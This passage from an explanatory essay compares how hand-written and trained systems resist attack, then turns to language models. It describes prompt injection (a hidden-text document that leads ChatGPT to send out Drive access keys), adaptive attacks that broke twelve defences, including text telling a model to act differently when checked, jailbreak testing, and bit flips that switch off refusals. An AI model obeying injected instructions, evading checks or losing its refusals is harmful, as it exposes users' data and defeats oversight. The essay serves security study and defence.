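Secret hashing keeps b low but does not reduce p. An attacker can slightly alter an item outside the set that the model already accepts, or change the features that the model relies on. As p approaches 1, so does the total, however good the backup is. The attacker may also be able to corrupt the training data, a risk that *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Learned Bloom Filters for Malicious URL Detection* examines for lists of dangerous web addresses.

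Almashaqbeh and colleagues designed two learned filters that resist attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers. Both add secret-key scrambling to an existing design, in which a model sorts items into groups and each group has its own backup filter. By the team's own analysis, they also use memory more efficiently than earlier secure filters without a model. The security proofs assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. So a trained component can be provably secure if the program around it limits the harm its mistakes can do. The proofs don't cover filters that accept new members after construction.

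### Recognising a known picture

Online services use perceptual hashes to find copies of known illegal pictures. A perceptual hash should stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. The hand-designed pHash shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, takes 64 measurements of its broad patterns of light and dark, and records each as one bit, depending on whether it is above or below the median. Two pictures match if few of their bits differ. In NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021 for scanning users' photographs, a neural network reduces the picture to 128 numbers, and a fixed calculation turns these into 96 bits.

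An attacker may want to change an illegal picture's hash so that the picture escapes detection, or to give a harmless picture the hash of an illegal one. In August 2021, programmers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software, and within a day someone had made two unrelated pictures with the same hash. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues used the network's gradient to find slight changes to a picture that would cause or prevent a match. Ordinary editing was sometimes enough to change the hash.

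Hand-designed hashes did no better in separate tests. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye attacked several, including pHash and Facebook's PDQ, without using their internals in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022). More than 99.9% of the altered pictures escaped detection while still showing the same thing. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) also produced false matches for PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA. A hand-designed hash is also calculated from pixels, so an attacker can estimate which small changes to a picture will change its output.

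Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues tested trained and hand-written hashing algorithms together in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024). They judged PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all considerably more robust than earlier work had suggested. The disagreement probably depends largely on how much an attacker may alter the picture and how many differing bits still count as a match. Neither this paper nor the earlier work gives much reason to think that training makes these algorithms easier or harder to attack. The job itself requires similar pictures to have similar hashes, which rules out the scrambling that protects a hash table.

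### Malware nobody has seen before

The oldest kind of malware detector looks for signatures, which are sequences of bytes found in a known malicious program but not in harmless ones. It gives few false alarms but can't recognise a program that has no signature yet. Schultz, Eskin and colleagues compared this method with trained classifiers in *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001). They had 4,266 programs and tested each method on programs that had not been used to build it. Signatures caught 34% of the malicious programs and flagged no harmless ones. The best trained detector, a version of naive Bayes, caught 98% but flagged 6% of the harmless programs.

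That is a large advantage for training, though it is probably smaller in practice. The researchers generated the signatures automatically, and human analysts might have chosen better ones. They also split the programs at random, so the training examples could include close relatives of a test program. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) later showed that trained detectors for Android malware do much worse when they are trained only on older programs and tested on newer ones. The 2001 test also didn't include anyone trying to evade either method.

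Researchers have evaded both hand-written and trained malware detectors. Christodorescu and Jha got known viruses past three commercial scanners with simple changes, such as adding instructions that do nothing (*Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, 2003). Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues attacked a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes by adding chosen bytes to the end of the file, where they don't affect what the program does (*Adversarial Malware Binaries*, 2018). Changing less than 1% of the bytes was usually enough to evade detection.

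These studies used different attackers and programs, so we can't use their success rates to rank the two methods. But one trick can get many malicious programs past a trained detector, while a change that breaks one signature gets one virus through. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber attached text from a popular video game to malicious programs, and the same text got most of them past a trained detector sold by Cylance. The spammers' good-word attack worked the same way, using words from legitimate mail.

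### One set of rules, two ways of scoring

A web firewall reads requests before they reach a website and blocks those that look like attacks, such as SQL injection. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, usually runs with the Core Rule Set, a public collection of hand-written pattern-matching rules. The firewall adds up points for the rules a request matches, as SpamAssassin does, but people chose its points as well as its rules.

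Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues took advantage of this in *Adversarial ModSecurity* (2023). They kept the hand-written rules but trained a model to decide how much each match should count. The training data included the protected website's own traffic and SQL injections rewritten to avoid detection. An SQL command can be rewritten in many ways, because changing its spacing, capital letters or comments often doesn't change its meaning. The trained version detected 21% more attacks than the standard firewall, with a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms, and was 42% more robust to rewritten injections.

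The comparison is unusually clean because both versions receive the same rule matches. It somewhat favors the trained version, which had learned from rewritten attacks of the same general kind, while the standard points were meant to suit every website. Training alone doesn't produce this robustness. In *WAF-A-MoLE* (2020), Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues repeatedly rewrote SQL injections, kept the versions that lowered a trained firewall's score, and got past every trained firewall they attacked.

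The table puts these results side by side:

| Task | Attack | Hand-written version | Trained version | Fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 10% more keys, chosen before construction | B+-tree: 1.1 times the size, same speed | PGM-index: 1.5 to 120 times the size, up to 1.22 times the lookup time, but still smaller than the B+-tree | Mostly: same keys, chosen against the PGM-index |
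| Database index | Keys added while running | B-tree: no test, but its design should prevent a crash | ALEX: out of memory after 423 to 692 insertions | No |
| Database index | Timing one's own lookups | B-tree: no measurable leak | PGM-index: 13% to 24% difference | Yes |
| Hash table | Keys that share a bucket | Hours instead of seconds; secret random hashing prevents it | No trained version in these studies | No |
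| Bloom filter | Searching for false positives | Succeeds unless the hashing uses a secret key | Succeeds through the model as well, unless the design limits it | Partly: proofs for both, no matched attack |
| Matching known pictures | Small changes to the picture | Over 99.9% escape in one study | Slight changes cause or prevent matches | Mostly separate studies; one joint test found both fairly robust |
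| Malware detection | None; unfamiliar programs | 34% caught, no false alarms | 98% caught, 6% false alarms | Same programs, but automatic signatures and a random split |
| Malware detection | Disguised programs | Simple changes beat three scanners | Changing under 1% of the bytes usually works | No: separate studies |
| Web firewall | Rewritten SQL injections | Standard points miss many | 42% more robust after training on such attacks | Mostly: same rules, but only the trained version had seen such attacks |

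## Do language models resist attack better than earlier trained systems?

The spam filters, picture classifiers and database indexes described so far each do one narrow job. A language model can read almost any text and act on it. It might therefore recognise a trick that no programmer anticipated and no training example covered. But it might also follow the attacker's instructions, which a spam filter can't do.

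### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens t₁ to tₙ it calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The program running the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

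Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email. The program around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence of tokens. Markers usually show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. The model has been trained to follow text after some markers more than after others, but nothing enforces this.

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, but in a prompt injection the attacker is usually an outsider and the user is the victim. The outsider only has to write something the model will later read. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes a demonstration by the researcher Michael Bargury, who prepared a document that looked like a company's policy on meetings and shared it with the victim's Google Drive. The document also contained 300 words of instructions in white, size-one type,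 which a person would hardly notice. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, ChatGPT also read those instructions, which were to search the Drive for access keys and pass them to the attacker.

### The comparison with SQL injection

This resembles the attack on the online shop's database, in which a customer's name became part of a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C warns that the resemblance can lead engineers to choose the wrong protection. Both attacks get a system to treat data as instructions. Engineers can enforce the distinction between the two in a database because it processes them differently, but a language model makes no such distinction.

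| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A visitor's text becomes part of a database command | A stranger's text becomes part of what the model reads |
| Separation of instructions and data | The database engine can keep them apart | The model only predicts the next token |
| Cure | Parameterised queries | None known |
| Blocking suspicious phrases | Unnecessary where queries are parameterised | Attackers can rephrase without limit |
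| Worst case | The attacker reads or changes the whole database, or runs code on its server | The attacker can use every tool the model can use |

David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. He instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that can be tricked into using its special rights for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is making the request. He argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner should limit what it can do and avoid using it where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

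The history of SQL injection also worries him. He says those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves, and that a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults. He now calls SQL injection rare in websites. That seems to conflict with its second place in MITRE's 2025 ranking, although MITRE ranks flaws disclosed in all kinds of software, including a lot of obscure software. In any case, a careful programmer can prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection.

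Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, also called prompt injection an unresolved problem in the architecture of generative AI. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, takes the same view. It urges organisations to put controls in what it calls the "harness", the layer around a model that handles planning, tool use and output checking.

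The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) made its advice stricter during 2026. It had recommended that AI applications flag actions an organisation had defined as risky, so that a person could approve them. *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) instead recommends that applications require a person's approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD wrote with American agencies, suggests that organisations first consider whether a lower-risk solution could do a repetitive task, or whether they need the task at all. By contrast, software that uses parameterised queries doesn't need a person to approve each customer's name before passing it to the database.

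### Twelve defences

Researchers have tried to build something like a parameterised query for language models. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data part. Its inventors reported very good results. But because the model only learns this separation, StruQ lacks a parameterised query's guarantee that data will never be treated as a command.

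Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested StruQ and eleven other defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences' inventors had tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with weak automated attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. The team suspected that this had made the defences look better than they were, as it had with early defences of picture classifiers.

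The team's attacks share a simple loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the promising ones, and uses them to propose better texts. They ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack follows the slope of the model's loss, as with pictures. It is unreliable here because text consists of separate tokens. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there may be no word slightly to one side of another word.
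- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the texts and receives a reward when they work. The rewards change its weights, so it gets better at attacking that particular defence.
- The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites some of them, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The attack may try up to 800 texts on each task.
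- Finally, more than 500 people competed for prizes in an online contest.

For each defence the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rates they describe for the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
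| RPO | Adds a computer-optimised instruction against harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate trained model looks for attacks | About 90% or more for each |
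| PIGuard | A separate trained model looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of these defences were first published with attack success rates near zero. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of assistants that use tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Against StruQ and the other trained defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker often imitated instructions from the system's owner. The only boundary was a habit the model had learned, so the attacker did not need to break one in the code.

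MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run. When the attacker didn't know, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on one model. When the team gave the attacker full details of the defence, the attacker wrote texts that told the model to behave differently in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The detectors also interfered with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's normal tasks without a detector, but only 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. PIGuard's relatively good score may therefore come partly from blocking too much, and the team could not tell how much of its protection would remain at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

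### What the contest adds

The contestants attacked ten models and five defences on tasks from AgentDojo, without being told which defences might be in place. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the search attack also tried, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search attack did.

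Hundreds of people together succeeded in every scenario, but one attacker can't expect the same, because most individual submissions failed. In the challenges with published rates for each model, between 0.0% and 43.7% of submissions worked. A low success rate doesn't prove that a model is secure, since many submissions came from beginners or from people sending the same thing repeatedly. But it does matter to an attacker who gets one chance, such as someone sending a single email to an assistant that reports suspicious messages.

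The rates in the table don't show which defences are stronger, because the team kept close to each inventor's own test. Success means a harmful answer for RPO, a particular phrase in the output for StruQ and an unauthorised action for MELON. The team also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. They chose defences to cover a range of ideas, so the twelve failures don't show how often defences fail in general. They left out designs in which ordinary code locks in the model's plan before the model reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed against those designs in most tasks.

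The original claims still don't hold, because a defence that lets through 1% of old attacks and 95% of new ones has mostly learned to recognise the old ones.

### A proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), the proof builds on the incompleteness theorems of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite list of axioms for mathematics always leaves something out or contradicts itself. Adding axioms to fill the gap leaves another. Vassilev argues that guardrails have the same limitation, so adding more will never stop every attack.

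The result can only apply to systems that do useful work, since a program that refuses every request has no such prompt. It proves that the prompt exists but gives attackers no method for finding it. By itself, it doesn't show that language models are easier to attack than other software, because most large programs also have undiscovered flaws. Vassilev thinks the practical goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend. He adds that new exploits in conventional software have often needed the resources of a state, though cheap AI searches are now reducing that advantage.

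### How many attempts?

Some models take much more work to attack than others. Nasr and colleagues ran a search attack against models with no added defences. It succeeded on every task against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, usually within about 14 attempts, and on 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini, where successful attacks took a median of 58 attempts. Even without defences, GPT-5 Mini resisted the attack better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with six of the seven defences the team added to it. The team expected a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini on most tasks too.

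A larger public contest in the spring of 2025 had similar results. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules. Only about one attempt in thirty succeeded, more than 60,000 in total, but every model broke its rules, most within 10 to 100 attempts on a given task. Many of the successful attacks also worked on other models.

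Some developers now publish success rates for different numbers of attempts, which are far more informative than a single rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report released with the model in November 2025, includes a test of prompt injection by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after a hundred would be

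1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rate is much lower than it would be if the attempts were independent and had equal chances of success, so some tasks were probably easy to attack and others very hard. More attempts help an attacker a lot at first and then less, and all hundred attempts failed on a minority of the tasks.

The kind of task matters at least as much. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that no injection succeeded in a test of programming work, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. The developer ran these tests itself, and newer models have since replaced both of these. Still, the results differ so much between tasks that a buyer could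 not judge the model's security from a single figure.

### Hours instead of minutes

A universal jailbreak is a method that works on a range of forbidden requests instead of just one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

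A fortyfold increase in the expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak is a real improvement, but it applies to the subject that developers guard most heavily, and seven hours is about one working day. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating that work until the developer blocks it.

Much of the improvement probably comes from layered classifiers, which are separate trained models that check what goes into a language model and what comes out. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on these examples. The output classifier checks each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated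 jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by about 24%.

Tests with human attackers are more convincing than fixed lists of attacks, which have misled people before. An early version withstood over 3,000 hours of attack by 183 people trying to win a prize for a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be useful. Anthropic then put the more practical version online for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

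*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that saves computation by working in stages. A check that needs very little computing power monitors the language model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In about 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's researchers designed and evaluated both systems, so an independent test would carry more weight.

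These results seem to conflict with those of Nasr and colleagues, who got past every detector they tried and concluded that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem. But the two groups tested different detectors on different problems. A classifier that protects against weapons advice can check the answer for usable information about the weapon, which must be there for the attack to succeed, however the user phrases the question. In a prompt injection, the harmful action may be deleting a file or sending an email, which the user might well have wanted, so the detector has to distinguish the user's requests from the attacker's. In several of the successful attacks, the text looked like a routine office notice, and a detector that blocked such text would also block many real notices.

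### Does understanding help?

The optimistic argument is that a language model can judge what a message is for. SpamAssassin matches phrases and Graham's filter counts words, so neither can tell an honest request from a dishonest one that uses the same words. A model that understands what a request is for could refuse a harmful one even when it takes a new form. More capable models should then be harder to attack, without anyone writing new rules.

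Some of the figures support this. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack succeeded on 30% of tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and on none against GPT-5 Mini. But that attack had been public for over a year, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 Mini on similar ones. The contest is better evidence because people invented new attacks during it. At most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini in any of the reported challenges, while as many as 43.7% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests some ability to recognise unfamiliar tricks, although training on a wide variety of attacks could have produced that ability without any real understanding.

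A language model's ability to understand text also gives attackers more ways to mislead it. The texts that told a model to behave innocently during MELON's second run worked only because the model could follow a conditional instruction. Other successful texts presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's task, or put a harmful question inside a story. A filter that counts words can't be misled this way because it can't follow such reasoning. Attackers can also have a language model write their attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gemini.

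Some deceptions can't be detected from the text alone, however well a model understands it. If a calendar entry mentions a new company rule about deleting old files, the model can't tell from the entry whether the rule exists. A new employee couldn't either, but could ask a colleague. A model that has to decide without checking will sometimes refuse real instructions or obey false ones.

Language models resist gradient attacks better than picture classifiers do. These attacks defeat an undefended picture classifier almost every time, but they are slow and unreliable on text. One well-known version queries the model about 256,000 times to find a 20-token suffix. However, many of the contestants who beat language models only had to write a believable message, whereas Szegedy and colleagues needed mathematics and access to the network's internals to make a classifier label a picture "ostrich".

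## What if the attacker alters the system instead of its input?

An attacker may also change the system itself, either by damaging a finished copy in a computer's memory or by planting a flaw during development. Neural networks withstand random damage somewhat better than hand-written programs, but they have very little advantage when an attacker chooses the damage. They have a reputation for coping well because millions of weights share the work, so losing a few should hardly matter, while one wrong character can stop a hand-written program from running.

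### Removing weights

Engineers often delete some of a network's weights to make it smaller and faster, which they call pruning. They usually measure the damage to a language model by its perplexity on ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A model that could only guess evenly among 20 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20, so lower perplexity is better.

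*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which engineers could remove 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it. But removing weights, or pruning, isn't always this harmless. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that two careful methods kept most models close to their original perplexity, a measure of prediction error, but one of them raised Falcon 7B's perplexity from 19.93 to 85.68. In *PIP* (2025), pruning 29% of a small model, OPT-1.3B, raised its perplexity from 17 to 99.

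Pruning is also a lenient test, because the engineer picks the weights that matter least. Subramanian and his co-authors did the reverse by setting to zero a few "super weights", single weights that cause unusually large values inside the network. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. But an attacker has to know where these weights are. In five other models, the researchers removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect.

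### Flipping bits

A computer stores each weight as bits, and an attacker can sometimes flip a bit without having permission to write to it. Memory chips hold bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row often enough that charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine.

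The damage from flipping a bit depends first on how the computer stores numbers. Many networks use floating-point numbers, which use some bits for an exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit 0.5 turns it into 32,768. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight was enough to ruin ResNet-18, a common picture classifier. Each 32-bit weight has one top exponent bit, so a hundred random flips, even accidental ones, would hit at least one such bit about 96% of the time and could ruin the network.

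Engineers often convert weights to 8-bit whole numbers to save memory. The value of a weight w is then

w = Δ · (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + b₀)

where Δ is a fixed step size and each b is a bit. No flip can change the weight by more than 128 steps, half of its range. Rakin and his colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%.

They then chose which bits to flip with a search that uses the gradient, as attacks on pictures do, but calculates how the loss would change with each stored bit instead of each pixel. The search tries flipping the bit with the steepest slope in each layer, keeps the one flip that raises the loss most, and repeats. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits reduced the accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Larger versions of the network needed only 11 flips.

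In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the same comparison for language models with 8-bit weights. They flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits at random, repeated this 1,000 times for each model, and counted a perplexity above 100 as a failure.

| Model | Random flips per trial | Trials in which the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% |
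| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% |

An attacker who could read the weights and calculate gradients needed 2 to 18 flips to make each of eight models fail, including these four.

In a smaller model, Liu and Chen traced some of the rare random failures to single bits. One of the numbers passed between that model's layers reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error Δw in a weight changes the output by x · Δw, where x is the number that the weight multiplies, so the same flip changes the output about thirty times as much when x is 6 as when it is 0.2. When they mixed the large values evenly among the others, which leaves the model's calculation almost unchanged, no model failed in the random trials and six of the eight survived 100 chosen flips. This is fairly good evidence that the fragility comes from a few places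 in the network with unusually large values.

Even 2 to 18 flips may be more than an attacker needs. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, score each weight by

|∂L/∂w| · max |Δw|

where the maximum covers all single flips that keep the weight within the normal range of its layer. They then try the 100 best candidates on the model. One flip was enough in every test that included floating-point weights, and in 11 of 14 tests restricted to 8-bit ones. It took Qwen3-14B, with nearly 15 billion weights, from 77% to 0% on a multiple-choice exam. Finding the flip took 18 minutes on one graphics processor. These are the best of three runs, scored on only 100 questions, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. An earlier team had flipped 500 sign bits in a smaller model without visible harm and thought language models fairly tolerant. Guo and colleagues ruined the same model with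 one.

An attacker may also want a model that still works. *TFL* (2026) describes PrisonBreak, an attack in which fewer than 25 bit flips switched off a model's refusals. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made the answers to over 90% of prompts run to the maximum length, which costs the owner money. The same flips can also work on other systems, because developers reuse published language models inside models that process images. In the set-ups tested in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), flipping a bit identified in the original model cut the derived model's accuracy by at least half.

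### The same flip in ordinary software

Researchers usually simulate these flips by editing a copy of the weights. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports a real attack on a graphics processor that two users shared. The attacker first found bits in the processor's memory that would flip, then arranged for the victim's picture classifier to load over one of them. The attacker couldn't choose which weight to hit, but could shift the victim's data and try again. The best of 50 tries, which took about half an hour, cut accuracy from 80% to under 0.5% because it flipped the top bit of a weight's exponent. Flips in less important bits did almost nothing. The attack also required error correction to be turned off, and two other types of processor showed no flips.

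*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has since weakened that last reassurance. Its attack produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips. The processor's error correction repairs one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, but three can pass as correct data. With error correction switched on, the attack could still crash the processor about once an hour.

An attacker who can flip bits in memory could also take over the whole machine by corrupting the tables that record which parts of memory each program may use. This attack targets conventional system software and gives the attacker far more than a broken classifier does. Machine code also has critical bits. On ordinary PC processors, the instruction "jump if equal" differs by one bit from "jump if not equal", so a single flip in the right place can make a program accept every wrong password. Trained systems and hand-written software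 can both fail after one well-chosen flip, and an attacker who can flip bits will often have a better target than the model's weights.

### Random edits to programs

Hand-written code is less brittle than people often assume. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested 22 programs totaling over 150,000 lines of C, including the search tool grep and the compression program bzip2. They copied, deleted or swapped random statements, one edit at a time, and ran each program's own tests. On average, 36.8% of the edited versions still passed every test, and the rate was at least 21% for every program. The researchers edited only code that the tests run, so the versions didn't pass simply because the edited code was never executed.

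Weak tests might miss the damage done by random edits, but programs with thousands of carefully built tests still tolerated a good share of them. The researchers also read 35 surviving versions of a simple sorting program, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result. Most programs can be written correctly in more than one way, and a random edit sometimes produces another correct version.

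This can be compared only roughly with the bit flips, because a statement contains many bits. One edit to a program of about 3,300 statements alters 3 in every 10,000 of them, the same share as in Liu and Chen's trials. The edit makes the program fail its tests about 63% of the time, while the language models failed at most 3.4% of the time. By that measure, trained networks with 8-bit weights withstand random damage much better than code.

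But passing the tests is weak evidence that an edited program is secure. Suppose the programmer of the faulty attachment reader had remembered to check the length of each file's name, and a random edit then deleted that check. The reader would still pass any test that uses normal names, but an attacker could take over the machine. Schulte and colleagues did not look for edits of this kind. They did try a test that checked only whether the sorting program compiled and ran without crashing. 84.8% of the edited versions passed it, but only about a quarter passed the real tests, so many of the programs that ran gave wrong answers.

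### Robust yet fragile

Physicists and engineers had noticed the same contrast between accident and attack in other systems. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, studied networks in the everyday sense, such as computers joined by cables. In what they call scale-free networks, most nodes have a few links and a small number of hubs have very many, so a random failure nearly always hits a minor node. On a map of the internet from that time, deleting 2.5% of the nodes at random did not lengthen the average path between the rest, but deleting the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*. A network whose links are spread evenly has no hubs to attack, but *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* notes that it withstands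 random failures less well.

The internet may have been a poor example. The engineer John Doyle and several colleagues argued in 2005 that its best-connected routers sit at the edges, where they serve many customers, so removing them would cut off those customers but leave the core working. The general point about hubs still holds.

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson had proposed a broader explanation in 1999, which they called highly optimised tolerance. It needs no hubs, only a designer, or a process such as evolution, that adapts a system to the troubles it usually meets. Their main example is a forest with firebreaks. In a simplified version, 100 trees stand in a row and the owner can dig two ditches that fire cannot cross. Lightning starts 95% of fires among the first ten trees. Even spacing would give groups of about 33 trees, and a typical fire would burn 33. The best plan for the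 owner is to make groups of 5, 5 and 90, with an expected loss of

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 90 = 9.25 trees

Compared with even spacing, the owner's placement of the ditches cuts the usual loss by over two thirds. But it raises the worst loss from 34 trees to 90, which an arsonist can cause if he knows where the ditches are.

Training fits this description well. It lowers the average loss on typical data without accounting for what a hostile bit flip would do. But programmers also write and test code for typical use, so the theory applies to them too. It explains why random tests make both kinds of system look more robust than they are, but it doesn't predict which one an attacker would find easier. Designers can also partly avoid the trade-off by planning for an attacker, as did the engineers who proved that seL4 confines an attacker to one compartment.

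### Healing the damage

Some emergent systems go further and repair themselves. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues built one from a grid of cells, each holding 16 numbers, four of which set its colour and transparency. At every step, a small neural network, the same in every cell, updates the cell's numbers using only those of the cell and its eight neighbours. The researchers trained this network until a single starting cell grew into a picture, such as a lizard. They also erased parts of the picture during training, and the finished automaton could regrow a lizard's missing tail.

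A year later the same group attacked its own work in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*. One of the group's automata recognises handwritten digits, and its cells exchange signals until they settle on the same answer. The researchers left the original rule alone but gave a small share of the cells a different one, trained to make the others give the wrong answer. The unaltered cells could then settle on eight, whatever the digit was. For the lizard, the researchers found a fixed change to the cells' numbers that made it lose its tail or turn red when applied at each step.

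When cells are erased, their neighbours can restore the missing information. A hostile cell instead sends false information through the same signals that the other cells rely on for repair. The automata had been trained to repair holes, but not to resist false signals. They show that a system can heal from damage and still be vulnerable to attack, but because they are tiny laboratory systems, they don't show how often this happens.

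### Planting a flaw through the training data

An attacker who cannot alter the finished system may be able to tamper with it before it is finished. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until the attacker supplies a trigger, such as an odd phrase. One way to plant a backdoor in a trained system is through its training data, as with the poisoned keys in database indexes.

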